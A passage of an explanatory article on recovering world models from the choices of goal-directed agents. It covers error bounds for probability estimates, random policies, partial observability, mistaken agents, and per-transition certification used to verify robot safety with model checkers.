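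A different bet could avoid this problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler goals, each of which the agent can meet in only two ways. One goal offers a choice between a single success and an unbroken series of failures. At the ledge, the robot would choose between "fall on the first attempt" and "make 50 attempts without falling". Neither option requires the robot to continue after a fall, so the bet still makes sense if the fall is permanent, although the proof assumes that the agent can always return.

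Cifuentes proves that the error with such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the square-root bound. Rare events are still hard to estimate, because with 50 attempts an optimal agent prefers the safe series for any P below about 5.6%, so the estimate is 0 for even more transitions than before. Detecting a fall with probability 0.001 would take a bet with about 6,900 safe attempts.

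### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 0.5. An agent that chooses between the two bets by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so with δ = 0.5 it could meet the requirement without revealing anything. The bound for agents that choose at random is looser. With 50 attempts and δ = 0, it is 0.11 for P = 0.5 and 0.035 for P = 0.001.

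The same bound holds if the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks identical to it. Such an agent can't tell when it has reached the door, but the bets have no deadline, so it can wander at random until it happens to push the door often enough. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed, so that it can choose between them at the start.

The result depends on goals that refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need the transition probabilities. For example, when every state looks the same, the probabilities don't affect the agent's best policy, so nobody can recover them from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions are recoverable in less extreme cases. A robot with a camera is probably one of these cases, because its instructions usually concern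 things it can see.

### When the agent is mistaken

Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own internal model, their procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a robot never fell during training and acts as if it never will. It bets against falling every time, so the extracted model contains no falls. The model checker then finds the robot safe, even though its mistake about falling makes it dangerous.

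A low failure rate δ in the real environment would rule this out. But δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, whose success rate on these bets depends on P, the number the engineer is trying to find.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that δ cannot stay low for all goals anyway. If an agent that reacts only to the current state and goal achieves 95% of the best success rate on some task, a goal that repeats the task 50 times reduces this to at most 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. They therefore certify one transition at a time. The agent chooses between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes" in N attempts, for each r from 0 to N − 1. If its failure rate on these bets is at most δ, each choice puts an upper or lower limit on P. For a certified transition, they prove that

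| estimate − P | ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 50 attempts and δ = 0, this is 0.0098, compared with 0.071 under the earlier bound at P = 0.5. At P = 0.001, the new estimate is also 0.0098. That is almost ten times P, but it is safer for verification than an estimate of 0.

To certify a transition, however, the software must check whether the true P lies within the limits implied by the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues suggest taking P from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. An engineer who has P could enter it into a PRISM model, so the certificate is useful for finding where the agent's choices fit the environment, not for filling in a missing transition.

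They also prove that you can't tell a capable agent in one environment from a confused agent in another by behavior alone. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a different transition model in which the same behavior would count as competent.

In the main experiment, the agents again planned with a model estimated from random steps. With N = 100, the share of sampled transitions that passed certification ranged from 7.3% (for δ = 0.01) to 40.2% (for δ = 0.15). In a separate 625-state maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when its task depended on uncertified ones. The main experiment sampled only transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so its error measurements do not cover rare accidents.
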